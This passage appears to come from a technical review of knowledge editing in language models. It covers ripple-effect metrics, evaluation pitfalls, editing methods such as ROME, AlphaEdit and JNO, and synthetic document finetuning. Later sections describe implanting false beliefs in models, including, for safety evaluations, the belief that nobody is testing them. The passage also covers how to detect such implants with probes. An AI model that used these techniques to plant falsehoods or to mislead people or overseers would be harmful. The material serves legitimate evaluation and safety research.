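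The second filter keeps only tests on facts the model could recall before the edit, which favours famous subjects. Cohen and colleagues built their popular subset because models often hold no facts about obscure people, which leaves nothing to modify. The filter also gives different models different tests. If one model could recall 40 of 100 preserved facts and another could recall 80, the second model's score probably covers many harder facts. A comparison of models should also report a score on the facts both could recall.

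Some methods can also skip an edit. Joint Neighbourhood Optimisation (JNO), the method in *Revisiting Ripple Effects*, plans each edit together with its related facts and makes no change if the plan looks unlikely to produce the intended answers. With LLaMA3 it skipped 31 of 839 requests. The scores rightly still cover all 839, but skipping an edit protects the preserved facts while leaving the dependent ones out of date. To check whether JNO's lead came from skipping requests, the researchers let other methods skip the same share. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan its edits, then rose from 63.1 to 66.0 on logical generalisation. JNO scored 72.1, so skipping accounted for part of its original lead over GLAME, but most of that lead remained.

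### Positive and negative ripple rates

*Revisiting Ripple Effects* defines one rate for each group of facts. Let $f$ be the original model and $f^+$ the edited one. For a given edit, $C_c$ is the set of dependent facts, each with a new correct answer $o_i^*$, and $C_s$ is the set of preserved facts, each with an unchanged correct answer $o_j$. The *positive ripple rate* is the share of dependent facts that the edited model gets right:

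$$\text{PRR} = \frac{1}{|C_c|}\sum_{i \in C_c} \mathbf{1}\{f^+(i) = o_i^*\}.$$

The *negative ripple rate* is the share of preserved facts that the original model got right and the edited model gets wrong:

$$\text{NRR} = \frac{1}{|C_s|}\sum_{j \in C_s} \mathbf{1}\{f(j) = o_j \text{ and } f^+(j) \neq o_j\}.$$

A high positive rate and a low negative rate are good. In one of the paper's examples, the edit moves the basketball player LeBron James from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. All the methods got the new team right, but they differed on both dependent facts and one of the two preserved facts.

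| Question | Correct answer | ROME | MEMIT | GLAME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent: where is his team based? | Los Angeles | Cleveland | Cleveland | Los Angeles |
| Dependent: what is its home arena? | Crypto.com Arena | Rocket Mortgage FieldHouse | Crypto.com Arena | Rocket Mortgage FieldHouse |
| Preserved: what is his nationality? | American | American | American | American |
| Preserved: which team drafted him? | Cleveland Cavaliers | Los Angeles Lakers | Los Angeles Lakers | Cleveland Cavaliers |
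| Positive ripple rate | | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Negative ripple rate | | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The negative rates in the table are based on the assumption that the unedited model correctly named the team that drafted James. The paper doesn't report the model's answers from before the edit. If the model already named the wrong team, the negative rate for ROME and MEMIT would be zero.

More generally, the negative rate counts only facts that the model knew but divides by all the preserved facts. Suppose there are ten preserved facts, of which the model knew five, and the edit makes it lose three of those. The formula gives 3/10, or 30%, yet the model has lost 60% of what it knew. The two figures are linked by

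$$\text{NRR} = (\text{share known before}) \times (\text{share of known facts lost}),$$

which here is 0.5 × 0.6. The rate can therefore never exceed the share known beforehand. A model that knew only 20% of the preserved facts and lost every one would have a negative rate of 20%, which looks mild.

If the study had first removed the facts that the model didn't know, the two figures would be equal, but it describes no such filter. Its results still limit how far apart the figures can be. AlphaEdit's average negative rate on GPT-J was 71.2%, so the unedited GPT-J must have known at least that share of the preserved facts. ROME's average rate on the same facts was 65.9%, so it kept between about 66% and 93% of what the model knew. Reporting the share known beforehand would replace this range with a single number.

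The positive rate doesn't depend on what the original model answered, so if the unedited model already placed James's team in Los Angeles, that answer still counts as a success of the edit. The formula also doesn't require the edit itself to have succeeded, so an evaluator should report the edit success rate alongside the positive rate. The study averages the rates over edits, so an edit with two preserved facts counts as much as one with twenty.

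### Multiple choice and free generation

A multiple-choice question is easy to mark but easier to answer, since the model only has to recognise the right option. It can also guess. If a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random among four options, an accuracy of $p$ corresponds to knowing a share

$$\frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

of the answers, so a score of 40% means that the model knew 20%. This correction fails if the model favours one letter and the answer key does too.

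CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities is even more lenient. After the Messi edit, a model can pass by giving "Inter Miami" a higher probability than "Paris Saint-Germain", even if it gives "Barcelona" a higher probability than either. Park and Jo instead had the model write an answer and checked whether the right name appeared in it. By that standard, LLaDA got 18% of CounterFact's neighbour questions right before editing and 19% after 500 edits, so the edits don't explain its low score. The much older and smaller GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% when it only had to give the right object the higher of two probabilities. Scores from the two kinds of test aren't comparable, even when both are called "specificity".

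When a model replies in free text, searching the reply for the correct name can pass wrong answers. The search accepts "Romania" when the answer is "Oman", because one word contains the other, and "He turned down Inter Miami" when the answer is "Inter Miami". Reply length also affects scores. When Park and Jo had the edited LLaDA write eight tokens instead of just enough for the answer, specificity rose from 19% to 28%, while success on the edited fact fell from 91% to 82%. A longer reply gives a name more chances to appear, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with the edit. An evaluator can catch many marking errors by reading a random sample of replies.

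Free generation is the better main test for an edit, because it is closer to how people use a model. Unlearning needs both free-generation and multiple-choice tests, because a model that won't write "Boris Johnson" may still choose his name from a list of four, which gives an attacker the answer.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

If an edit makes the model forget which team drafted James, the model may answer "I don't know" or "the Lakers". Both answers raise the negative ripple rate by the same amount, though the second is more likely to mislead someone. Counting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately is more informative.

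For a single score, the evaluator can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model with credence $p$ in its best answer then expects $p - c(1-p)$ points from giving it, so answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c = 3$ it is 75%. The evaluator should choose $c$ according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. When the best answer to a question is an uncertain one, abstaining is correct and should earn a point, so these questions need a different rule.

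A wrong answer also helps to show what went wrong. "The Lakers drafted him" repeats the new object from the edit request, which suggests that the edit attached it to too many relations. "The Chicago Bulls drafted him" would point to more general damage. For dependent facts, the old answer suggests that the edit didn't spread. But most of the RippleEdits failures that Cohen and colleagues analysed were of other kinds, so an evaluator who looks only for the old answer will miss many failures.

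### Several phrasings

One question per fact isn't enough, because an edit may work only for the wording used in training. Park and Jo compared their methods with a restricted form of finetuning on 500 CounterFact edits to LLaDA. Finetuning succeeded on 99% of the original prompts but only 28% of the paraphrases, while the corrected version of MEMIT scored 95% and 64%. An evaluator who checked only the original prompt would pass nearly all the finetuned edits on to the dependent test, although most of them fail when the wording changes.

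When a test asks about the same fact in several phrasings, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of three phrasings correctly, independently of the others. It passes 87.5% of the time if one correct answer is enough, as in MQuAKE, and 12.5% of the time if all three must be correct. Its average score is 50%. For dependent and preserved facts, a sensible default is to report the average, along with the share of facts that pass on every phrasing as a measure of reliability. For a removed fact, the edit should count as a failure if any phrasing brings out the answer, because an attacker can try as many phrasings as they like.

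### Written reasoning

A model that answers immediately has to combine the facts internally. If it can write out its reasoning, it can first name Messi's club and then work out the league. Park and Jo's main tests prevent this by allowing only as many tokens as the answer needs.

Running the dependent questions with and without reasoning separates two faults. If the model fails without reasoning and passes with it, it probably has both facts but doesn't combine them unaided. If it fails both ways, one of the facts may be missing, and the evaluator should ask about each separately. Reasoning can also make the answers worse. The model may recall that Messi lives in Paris and conclude that he must still play there, or decide that the edited fact is a mistake. These are still failures of the edit, because people will use the model with reasoning turned on.

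After unlearning, testing the model with reasoning is stricter than testing it without, because the model may deduce the removed fact from facts that remain. The evaluator should search the reasoning as well as the final answer, since a model can write "that would be Boris Johnson" in its reasoning and then answer that it doesn't know.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Hase and colleagues argue that editing methods should be compared using equal amounts of computation. Working out the consequences of a new fact takes computation, so a method that uses ten times as much should do better, and its higher score doesn't show that it uses computation efficiently.

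Park and Jo include a control of this kind. Their correction raised LLaDA's success on edits with four-token answers from 27% to 73%, but it used four times as many optimisation steps. With the same number of steps, the uncorrected method reached 39%. Extra computation therefore accounts for 12 of the 46 percentage points, and training on half-filled answers accounts for the other 34. These scores are for the edited fact, but the same control would work for dependent facts.

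The evaluator also has to decide which steps to count when timing an edit. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects*, JNO takes 6.95 seconds per CounterFact edit on LLaMA3, compared with 6.08 for AlphaEdit. That excludes the time needed to find the dependent and preserved facts, which the researchers did beforehand. Leaving that step out is reasonable for a benchmark that reuses the same lists many times, but an engineer with one new fact has to do it. A larger list may not be worth the extra time. Adding facts two steps away raised one variant's time from 6.34 to 10.53 seconds per edit, while its logical generalisation score rose only from 69.7 to 70.3.

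In-context editing and written reasoning take little time when the engineer makes the edit but add time to every later answer. If a weight edit takes 60 seconds and reasoning adds one second to each answer, the two take the same total time after 60 questions. A fair comparison therefore depends on how often people will use the edited model.

Methods being compared should also receive the same information. JNO edits a list of dependent facts along with the main one, so a test on those facts would partly measure direct editing. The researchers gave the rival methods the same lists, and built the lists without looking at the test questions. They also suggest leaving some dependent facts off the lists, to show more clearly whether an edit spreads to unlisted facts.

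### From scores to faults

The patterns below are starting points for an investigation, and more than one can appear in the same results.

| Pattern of scores | Likely fault | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The edited fact fails in every wording | The edit didn't take | Compare short and long answers, and leave the dependent scores aside for now |
| The edited fact passes in the original wording but fails in paraphrases | The model learned the wording | Repeat the success check with new phrasings before scoring dependent facts |
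| The new object beats the old one in probability, but the model writes something else | The edit is too weak | Look at the model's most likely answer |
| The edited fact passes, but dependent facts keep their old answers | The edit didn't spread, or a connecting fact is missing | Ask for the connecting fact alone, then allow written reasoning |
| Dependent facts fail without reasoning and pass with it | The model has the facts but doesn't combine them unaided | Check that the reasoning uses the edited fact |
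| Dependent facts change to unexpected answers | The model has a different connecting fact, or the answer key is wrong | Compare the answers with the model's own beliefs from before the edit |
| Preserved facts change to the new object | The edit is too broad | Test other relations of the same subject, and the same relation for other subjects |
| Preserved facts fail on all subjects, and the text becomes repetitive | General damage to the model | Run a broad knowledge test and try a smaller update |
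| The dependent score is high, but few edits took | The score covers only easy edits | Score all requests, then the edits that both methods made |
| The negative ripple rate is low, but the model knew few preserved facts | There was little to lose | Divide the losses by the number of facts known beforehand |
| After unlearning, direct questions fail but multiple choice or reasoning brings out the fact | The method suppressed an answer and left the knowledge in place | Look for facts that still imply the removed one |

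## What the tests have found about current methods, and why

Weight editing usually succeeds on the fact it targets, but it still leaves some dependent facts unchanged and alters some facts that should stay the same. The clearest recent measurement comes from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026), which compares five methods on GPT-J. For each edit from RippleEdits, the researchers listed some dependent facts and some that should be preserved, changed only the requested fact, and tested both lists.

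| Method | Positive ripple rate (dependent facts right) | Negative ripple rate (preserved facts lost) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET, a refinement of MEMIT | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

The facts that should have stayed the same were hard cases because they had the same subject as the edit. For an edit that changes the US president, they include the country's capital, currency and language. A rate of 64.7% therefore doesn't mean the model forgot two-thirds of what it knew about the world.

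The 62.5% looks high compared with other results. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested 120 edits from the popular subset of RippleEdits. On LLaMA2-7B, ROME changed the edited fact 99% of the time but scored only 20% on compositionality I and 4% on compositionality II. MEMIT scored 18% and 3%. The two studies used different questions, so both sets of figures can be right, but neither shows that editing a fact reliably updates the facts that depend on it.

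Compositionality II may be so hard because the prompt doesn't name the edited subject. To answer which club Antonela Roccuzzo's husband plays for, the network must first identify the husband as Messi. ROME edited layer 5 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers, and the network may not identify him until after that layer. Cao and colleagues also built MEGA, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the activations in later layers while the model answers. It scored 25% on the same questions, though it changed the edited fact only 82% of the time. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because MEGA also uses a classifier to select which questions an edit concerns.

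GPT-J dates from 2021, but newer models have brought only limited improvement. The June study also reports results for Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3-8B, in tests where every method edited the listed neighbours along with the main fact. AlphaEdit scored 60.4 on logical generalisation with both the Qwen model and GPT-J, and 60.5 with LLaMA3. Its relation specificity score rose from 31.8 with the Qwen model to 43.6 with GPT-J and 55.7 with LLaMA3. The larger models therefore preserved more of the facts that should not have changed, but were no better at updating dependent facts.

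Models trained to reason may also be harder to edit. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit changed the target fact 97.8% of the time in LLaMA3-8B but 83.4% of the time in Qwen-4B-Thinking. However, Qwen-4B-Thinking is only one reasoning model, and it is half the size of LLaMA3-8B.

### Why dependent and preserved facts move together

ROME's formula shows why one edit can both fail to spread and cause damage. It adds $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$ to a weight matrix, where $k_*$ is the key for the edited subject. For any other key $k$, the value that the matrix returns therefore changes by

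$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \Lambda\,(k_*^{T}C^{-1}k).$$

The bracket is a single number that measures how much $k$ resembles $k_*$. The edit always moves the value along $\Lambda$, and this number sets how far. Nothing in the formula represents whether the other fact should change. A question about Messi's birthplace uses almost the same key as a question about his club, so the edit affects both.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects* derives a limit on how far an editor can avoid this. Let $\Delta$ be the change to the matrix, $B$ the most it can stretch any vector, and $d$ the cosine similarity between the edited key $k$ and the key of a preserved fact. If the preserved value must not move at all, only the part of $k$ at right angles to the preserved key can carry the edit, so

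$$\lVert \Delta k \rVert \le B\,\lVert k \rVert \sqrt{1-d^2}.$$

With $d = 0.6$, the edit can have 80% of its full strength. With $d = 0.99$ it can have 14%, and if the keys are identical it can't change anything. A larger $B$ would compensate, but a larger update could also disturb other facts more. This probably explains why AlphaEdit has the highest negative rate in the table, although it was designed to protect other knowledge. It keeps the update away from directions that a general collection of keys uses, but it can't block the direction for Messi without blocking the edit.

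The researchers then divided the edits into thirds by several measures to see how keys relate to results. Preserved facts did worse when their keys were close to the edited key, and most clearly when their keys were tightly clustered with one another. Dependent facts did best when their keys were moderately close to the edited key. When the keys were very close, scores could fall again, because facts with similar keys may need different new answers. "Inter Miami" and "Major League Soccer" are both correct after Messi's transfer, but it is hard for one matrix to map nearly the same key to two distant values. These are correlations in existing data, and the researchers don't claim they show causation.

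### Planning an edit with its neighbours

JNO, the June study's own method, takes these limits into account before it changes any weights. It chooses a new value $v_i$ for the edited fact and for each listed dependent fact by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2.$$

The first sum makes each value produce its new answer $o_i^*$. The second keeps changes small, especially for a fact whose key is similar to a preserved fact's key, with $d_i$ being the highest such similarity. The third pulls pairs of new values together, with a weight $s_{ij}$ that grows as the distance between their keys shrinks. JNO skips the edit if, even with the planned values, the model is unlikely to give the right answer for the edited fact or for more than one dependent fact.

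The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B, with every method editing the same neighbourhoods.

| Score | Best rival | JNO, making every edit | JNO, skipping some |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited fact | 99.2 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalisation | 63.1 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Composition (I and II) | 49.3 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 68.5 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 58.7 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
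| Preservation | 49.7 | 57.2 | 63.8 |

Planning alone mainly improves results on preserved facts. It adds about three points on logical generalisation and composition, but falls slightly short of the best rival on subject aliasing. Skipping edits adds a surprising amount, given that JNO skips fewer than 4% of them. The researchers make the edits in sequence on one model, so a bad edit can damage later ones.

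Removing one part of the objective mostly hurts the side that part was meant to protect, which supports the account of why the two sides are linked. Without the second sum, relation specificity falls from 72.4 to 56.1, while logical generalisation hardly changes. Without the third sum, composition falls from 58.2 to 47.4.

JNO still fails four in ten composition questions, and it does worse on questions that need more steps. On 200 MQuAKE cases, it scored 46.4 on two-step questions and 24.5 on four-step ones, while the best competing method scored 43.6 and 21.2. These scores are low even though the test was lenient, since a model could pass by giving the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

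### Gradient similarity

A related explanation looks at all of a model's parameters instead of the keys in one layer. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that an edit spreads to a fact if the same parameters support both. They measure this with the cosine similarity between two gradients:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

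Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for a related fact. If an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, the related fact might be the language he speaks, which should change from English to Arabic. Kim and colleagues use the same idea in their approximation for unlearning, in which a small training step on one answer changes another answer to the extent that the two gradients point the same way.

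Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with questions from RippleEdits. They sampled 50 responses to each question and counted how many contained the right answer. They also measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose, both on its own and relative to the rise for the edited fact. All three measures correlated positively with gradient similarity, and the highest correlation was 0.85.

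The points on Qin and colleagues' graphs form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between these two groups. Calculating the correlation for successful edits alone would show how well the measure predicts spread.

They use gradient similarity to explain three failures:

- After the DiCaprio edit, the models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation are very similar, so raising one raises the other.
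- The models also give "Syria" as his language. "Syria" as an answer to that question has a gradient much closer to the edit's than "Arabic" does.
- An edit made in English may fail in Chinese. In Baichuan, a bilingual model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages have a similarity near zero.

The paper's abstract associates all three failures with very low gradient similarity, but the negation failure comes from very high similarity. A better summary is that gradient similarity can be high when the answers should logically differ and low when they should be the same.

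Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for preserved facts, and took this to confirm that the measure applies to facts that should change. But if an edit spreads wherever gradients align, it should also disturb preserved facts with similar gradients, so this result counts against the simplest version of the account.

Later results are also mixed. *Revisiting Ripple Effects* reports that, for most of the five methods it tested, dependent facts did better when their gradients were similar to the edited fact's. The link between gradient similarity and damage to preserved facts was weaker. In *PrivUn*'s experiment with gradient ascent on personal data, the correlation was strong. Gradient ascent follows the gradient directly, whereas ROME computes its update differently, so it makes sense that gradients predict the effects of gradient ascent better. Nobody has shown that gradient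 similarity causes the spread. An experimenter could test this by training two copies of a model so that a pair of facts has similar gradients in one and dissimilar gradients in the other, then making the same edit to both.

### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

The methods so far work from a single sentence, or from a short list of them. *Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) instead gives the model thousands of texts that take the new fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum and colleagues describe the procedure:

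1. Write a description of several paragraphs of a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, and then write the documents and revise them.
3. Put a short tag before each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two precautions, the model tends to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.
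4. Train the model on the mixture by low-rank finetuning, with the same next-word objective as in its original training.

Variety matters more than repetition. When Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on paraphrases of the description instead, the fact spread less well.

They tested facts in four groups, ranging from claims that the model had no reason to doubt to claims that contradict basic science.

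| Group | Example of an implanted fact |
| --- | --- |
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

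Besides the questions about indirect consequences, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, the tests of generality included practical tasks. A model that believes bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. On these tasks too, SDF and the persuasive system prompt usually worked, except on obvious falsehoods, and AlphaEdit mostly failed. (The prompt was the best of 20 that a language model had written for each fact.)

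The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which needs statements with a subject, an old object and a new one. Slocum and colleagues therefore had to break each description into single sentences and rewrite them in that form. The scores for events after the training data end also overstate the effect of editing, because the unedited model often already treated the false version as plausible. Its training data did not include the fall of the Assad government in Syria, for instance.

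### Whether the implanted fact survives a challenge

A model might apply an implanted fact but abandon it as soon as someone objects. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

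Prompted models often conceded, while SDF models mostly held their position and sometimes used details from the synthetic documents to try to persuade the opponent. SDF models held to obvious falsehoods less consistently. For example, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the implanted facts. In one case the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but it still answered 450°F. The model rarely reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

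Smaller models with edited weights do much worse when a prompt questions the edited fact. In Cao and colleagues' tests of such prompts, ROME on GPT2-XL scored 36% on one set and 7% on another, although it had changed the fact itself in every case.

### What the network represents

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model treats a claim as true or has only learned to act as if it were. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to separate true general-knowledge statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted facts. When a claim had been implanted by SDF or prompting, the probes usually labelled it true and the original fact false, except for the most obvious falsehoods.

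In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the SDF facts about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

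A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected the documents' style rather than disbelief.

These tests provide much less evidence about the facts an edit should preserve. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found damage that a general knowledge test would miss. They asked models whether various things were real, including Hogwarts and an invented river, the Ondari. Models that had each learned one false fact through SDF became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's. A method that makes a model believe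 one falsehood may therefore make it more likely to believe others.

SDF also takes much more work than a weight edit. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (May 2026) suggests adjustments to the standard recipe, and Sutradhar and Roger cite it on how such training can degrade a model in ways unrelated to the new fact. A commenter on the post reports that generated documents kept stopping mid-sentence after 200 to 300 words, and attributes this to the output format they had requested. Reading a sample before training on tens of thousands of generated documents could catch such problems.

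### A false fact in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate training run for every fact, because an evaluator may need to give a model many false beliefs during safety evaluations, such as the belief that nobody is testing it. They trained one model on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a tag before each document. An evaluator can then put a new fact in the tag and use the model as an ordinary chatbot. This is in-context editing with a model trained to treat the context as knowledge.

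One study measured how often Qwen3-8B acted on a fact given in its prompt, but never seen in training, without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points per tenfold increase. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on two public datasets.

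This measure is stricter than a test of ripple effects needs to be. In another comparison, the original model acted on the fact in the tag in 30% of its responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. A model that says "According to the information provided, Messi plays for Inter Miami, so he plays in Major League Soccer" has drawn the right conclusion, so an evaluator interested in consequences should count that answer as correct and report separately whether the model named its source.

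The trained model answered questions about causes and made rough numerical estimates nearly as well as models that had learned each fact through SDF. It did worse when the question contradicted the fact. For example, one false fact placed New York City in the Himalayas as the capital of Canada, and a test question asked for the best ferry routes to see the city's skyline. The model also backed down more often when a user insisted that it was wrong.

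Sutradhar and Roger then counted how often the network's middle layers pointed towards words such as "false" and "incorrect" during an answer. The count was high when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, but in the trained model it was about as low as for a true fact. Reinforcement learning further reduced how often the model cited the prompt, but the reward used in training was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. In early trials on safety scenarios, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

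### Editors trained to propagate

Another approach trains the editor to change dependent facts. In *PropMEND* (2025), Zeyu Leo Liu, Greg Durrett and Eunsol Choi train gradient-adjusting networks like MEND's, but with the goal that the updated model can answer multi-step questions that rely on the new fact. Qin and colleagues suggest that gradients determine where an edit spreads, and PropMEND learns to redirect those gradients.

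On RippleEdits, PropMEND achieved almost twice the accuracy of earlier methods on difficult questions whose answers don't appear in the injected fact. Liu, Durrett and Choi then built a second dataset to test subjects and relations that the editor had not seen in training. PropMEND still outperformed the other methods there, but by a much smaller margin. The editor seems to have learned partly how to propagate facts and partly which relations go together. For example, training on many edits in which a change of club alters a player's league may not teach it that a change of owner alters a newspaper's politics.

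Sutradhar and Roger's result is more encouraging, because training on more facts kept improving performance on new ones. But their model reads the new fact in the prompt every time it answers, whereas PropMEND has to store it in the weights, so their success doesn't show that PropMEND's task is achievable.

### Three explanations of a failed ripple

Suppose an edited model outputs both that Messi plays for Inter Miami and that he plays in Ligue 1. Hase and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for this contradiction, each predicting different results: the editing method failed, the model was never consistent, or the model is reproducing the views of many authors who disagree.

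| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The method failed | Give the same model the same fact by another method | The league changes too |
| The model was never consistent | Ask about the clubs and leagues of players nobody has edited | The same contradictions appear |
| The model voices many authors | Ask both questions as a French fan's diary, a Miami newspaper and an encyclopedia would put them | Each voice is consistent, but the voices disagree |

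Slocum and colleagues' comparison is close to the experiment in the first row. When SDF implanted facts in the same model, the model could use them in its indirect answers, so much of AlphaEdit's failure must come from the method. The comparison would be cleaner if both methods received the same information and the synthetic documents left out the consequences to be tested.

There is also evidence that models are inconsistent before anyone edits them. The small model in the Bayesian test failed its coherence checks from the start. To measure how many failures editing causes, an evaluator can match each edited fact with an unedited one for which the model knows both steps. If the model combines the steps for 60% of unedited players and 20% of edited ones, its failure rate is 80% on edited players, and editing accounts for 40 percentage points of that.

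The explanation based on many authors has had the least direct testing. It could account for the model that applied the inverse cube law in calculations but rejected it in a critique, because a textbook exercise and a fact-check are different kinds of writing. A single weakly held belief could also account for this. Asking the same model for calculations and critiques in several voices would help to separate the two explanations. If the answers change with the voice, the explanation based on many authors fits better, but if they change only with the task, the model probably has one fragile belief.

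Whether a model has beliefs to revise depends partly on what counts as a belief. Slocum and colleagues draw on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing a belief when doing so helps predict behaviour. By that standard, a model can believe one thing and not another. Attributing a belief about cakes to the SDF model predicts its recipes, its code and its replies to critics, while attributing belief in the inverse cube law predicts only some of its answers. Sutradhar and Roger use a similar standard, but they don't claim that the model believes facts about its own situation, because it may simply be going along with what it has read.

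Someone who rejects this standard might require a belief to aim at truth, and a model that accepts whatever its documents repeat doesn't obviously have that aim. Under either definition of belief, an edit fails the user if the model still outputs that Messi plays in Ligue 1.

### The case against editing models

Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad argue in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023) that developers shouldn't rely on direct editing to correct factual errors. Language models don't store facts systematically, so correcting facts one at a time can't make the models reliable. Editing also encourages people to rely on models for facts when they shouldn't. Pinter and Elhadad prefer systems that look facts up in an external source, or that trace each statement to a text. They accept that editing can help researchers understand how models work, but advise against any product that depends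 on it.

The ripple results strengthen their argument, because if editing one fact about a country disturbs most of the neighbouring facts tested, a developer who makes thousands of corrections may introduce more errors than they remove. JNO reduces the damage, but its creators warn that no finite list of neighbours guarantees correct answers about facts outside the list.

However, a system that looks facts up still has to reason from them. It can retrieve the news of Messi's transfer and still place him in the French league if the model doesn't combine the news with the fact of which league Inter Miami plays in. In-context editing did better than weight editing in the 2023 RippleEdits tests. But in Cao and colleagues' tests on LLaMA2-7B, it got the edited fact right 93% of the time and scored only 6% on compositionality I, below ROME and MEMIT. Retrieval makes a fact easier to correct and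 to trace to a source, but the fact's consequences still need testing.

The argument is also weaker when nobody relies on the edited model for facts. Researchers who implant a false belief to study how a model behaves want the model to be consistently wrong. A developer who must remove a private address can't do so by adding a database, because the address remains in the weights.
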